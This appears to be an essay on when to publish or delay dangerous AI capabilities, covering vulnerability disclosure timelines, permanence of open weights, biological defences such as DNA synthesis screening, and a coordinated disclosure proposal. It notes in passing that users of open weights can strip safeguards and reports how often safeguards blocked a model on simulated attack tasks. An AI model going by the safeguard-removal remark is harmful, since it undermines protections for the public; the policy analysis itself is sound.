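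Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 analysis explains why the same delay can be useful in one field and nearly useless in another by comparing what publication gives attackers and defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have learned the information anyway or can't apply it. Defenders gain a lot if publication brings more people to work on a countermeasure, if an effective one exists, and if it can reach everyone cheaply. In 2020, software flaws met these conditions better than most dangers.

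Attackers have since become more likely to find a flaw independently, which strengthens one part of that case for openness. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so 90 days of secrecy no longer protects users as well as it once did. VulnCheck saw the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rise from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, although some may have had causes other than independent discovery.

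The other parts look worse than they did in 2020. Attackers used to need skill and time to turn a published flaw into an attack, and models now provide much of the skill and save much of the time. Patches still work, but they appear slowly, and those written by AI can introduce new flaws. Anthropic had let the 90-day deadline pass on some serious flaws without publishing them, and in November it gave the programmers responsible another 30 days.

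The analysis also explains why Anthropic was consistent when, in November, it shortened the secrecy period for flaws while still restricting Mythos to vetted organisations. Defenders learn what to repair when a flaw is published, but publishing the model would help attackers find flaws that nobody has repaired yet.

### Why some releases are permanent

A developer that delays publication can still publish later, but it can't undo publication, because a scientific paper ends up in libraries, on hard drives and in readers' memories. Journals can retract papers, but a retraction only warns readers that the results are unreliable, so it doesn't help when a paper is dangerous because its results are correct.

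Open weights are just as permanent, because copies still work after a website deletes the files. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes, which KIberblick calls a brutal hardware hurdle. It won't run on ordinary laptops, but a company or an organised criminal group can rent large enough computers.

A developer can switch off a hosted model but can't take back what it has already produced. An attacker who used the model to find a flaw still knows about the flaw, and a competitor that trained another model on its answers keeps that model.

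When a developer is unsure how dangerous a model is, caution is the better choice because open weights can't be withdrawn once published. But the delay has to be useful. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic's tests suggest that this achieved little, and users of open weights can remove safeguards anyway. Z.ai could have let outside defenders scan important software during those two weeks, and users could not have undone any resulting fixes.

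### Why biology needs more time

A software company can patch millions of computers overnight, but biological defenses take much longer. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first vaccines to pass large trials became available that December. That was extraordinarily quick, but too late for the first two waves in many countries. Even a matched flu vaccine takes months to roll out, and nobody can prepare a matched vaccine for a pathogen that does not yet exist.

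Surveillance means looking for unusual infections in patients, animals or sewage. It can shorten the time between the first cases and the response, but can't prevent those cases. It also has to run continuously, including in poor countries where an outbreak may begin, so a government can't build it in the few months between one AI model and the next.

DNA synthesis screening could help earlier. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialised companies. A company that screens compares each order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks who the customer is. If something looks worrying, an expert examines the order, and the company can question the customer or refuse the order.

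Many large DNA suppliers already screen orders voluntarily, but they bear a cost that suppliers who don't screen avoid. This is a good argument for making screening a legal requirement, as AI executives and others asked American lawmakers to do in June. Governments would also need to keep the lists of dangerous sequences up to date and inspect the companies, and other countries would need similar rules, since DNA is easy to ship. All this takes years, though it needs no scientific breakthrough.

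Five months of delay would therefore achieve much less in biology than in software. But a dangerous biological ability may be harder to use once it has spread. In the 2025 laboratory trial, beginners with AI models were no more likely to complete the central tasks than those without them. This difficulty could give governments more time, but nobody knows how much, and the models in that trial are now old.

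Early access also matters less for biological defence than for cybersecurity. A security team needs a powerful model, or someone else's results from one, to find the flaws that the model could exploit, but a DNA supplier can start screening orders without access to the model. Governments therefore don't have to wait for a developer's warning to start on biological defences, and they waste any delay that ends before they have started.

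### Telling defenders early

Since 2024 some researchers have wanted governments to set up a system for coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. It would adapt the private reporting of software flaws to abilities that have no patch. The process would have three main stages:

1. A developer, an outside tester or an independent researcher finds a hazardous ability and reports it to a coordinator, preferably one inside the government. The law would require some reports, and others would be voluntary.
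2. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and passes it to the agencies and companies that can respond. Each kind of danger has a lead agency, so that nobody assumes someone else is dealing with it.
3. These defenders prepare before the public learns about the ability. They might repair critical systems, work on countermeasures or ask the developer to add safeguards.

If a model turned out to be very good at hacking, the government and the developer could use it to secure power stations and hospitals before releasing it. If a free tool for designing biological molecules improved sharply, officials might have no release to delay, but they could follow its progress and start on countermeasures.

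The June 2026 executive order created a partial, voluntary version of this proposal that covers only hacking. Glasswing's figures suggest that the order's 30 days of early government access are enough to find thousands of flaws but repair only a small share of them. The full proposal would also cover biology and accept reports from people outside the companies.

Supporters of reporting dual-use capabilities to a coordinator admit that the definition of such a capability is still vague. Companies worried about liability might report everything and swamp the coordinator, while those worried about bad publicity might report nothing. Governments also hack, and an intelligence agency that learns about a powerful new capability may want to use it before defenders fix the weaknesses it exploits. The coordinator should therefore answer to an agency whose main job is protection.

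National borders also limit advance warning, because American law can't easily make a Chinese developer report a model before release. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the weights appeared. Defenders can still learn from an assessment published soon after release that their time to prepare is over, and governments would find it easier to agree to exchange such warnings than to restrict the models.

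### Who has to wait

SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic chose Glasswing's members based on how much damage an attack on their software could cause. For most of them, a major incident could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration access because one repair can protect millions of users if they install the update.

Selection by size works badly for organisations that write their own software. A regional hospital or a city government may have programs that nobody else uses, and no Glasswing partner will repair them. Its staff can apply for Anthropic's verified access, but approval may not help them much. On a test of simulated attacks, safeguards blocked Claude Opus 5.5 on 46 of 50 tasks for customers in the basic defensive tier. The next tier is for authorised attacks on a customer's own systems or a client's. There, no tasks were blocked, and the model completed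 34 of the 50. Blocking simulated attacks makes sense for someone who only analyses flaws, but a defender who wants to know which flaws an attacker could use needs the higher tier.

Open-source volunteers benefit from other people's access but also have to handle the resulting reports. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because it received so many. Anthropic now offers some volunteers free scans and six months of free access to Claude. It also tries to include a patch or another remedy with each report, which helps volunteers more than a list of flaws alone.

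An open model gives the same tool at once to everyone without access to the restricted one, including hospitals and city governments. This is the best argument against long restrictions, and it becomes stronger once serious attackers have comparable models. But finding a flaw helps defenders only if they can get it repaired. Many organisations depend on old devices whose makers have closed or stopped issuing updates. They can only disconnect or replace those devices, and many will need more than five months to find the money for replacements.
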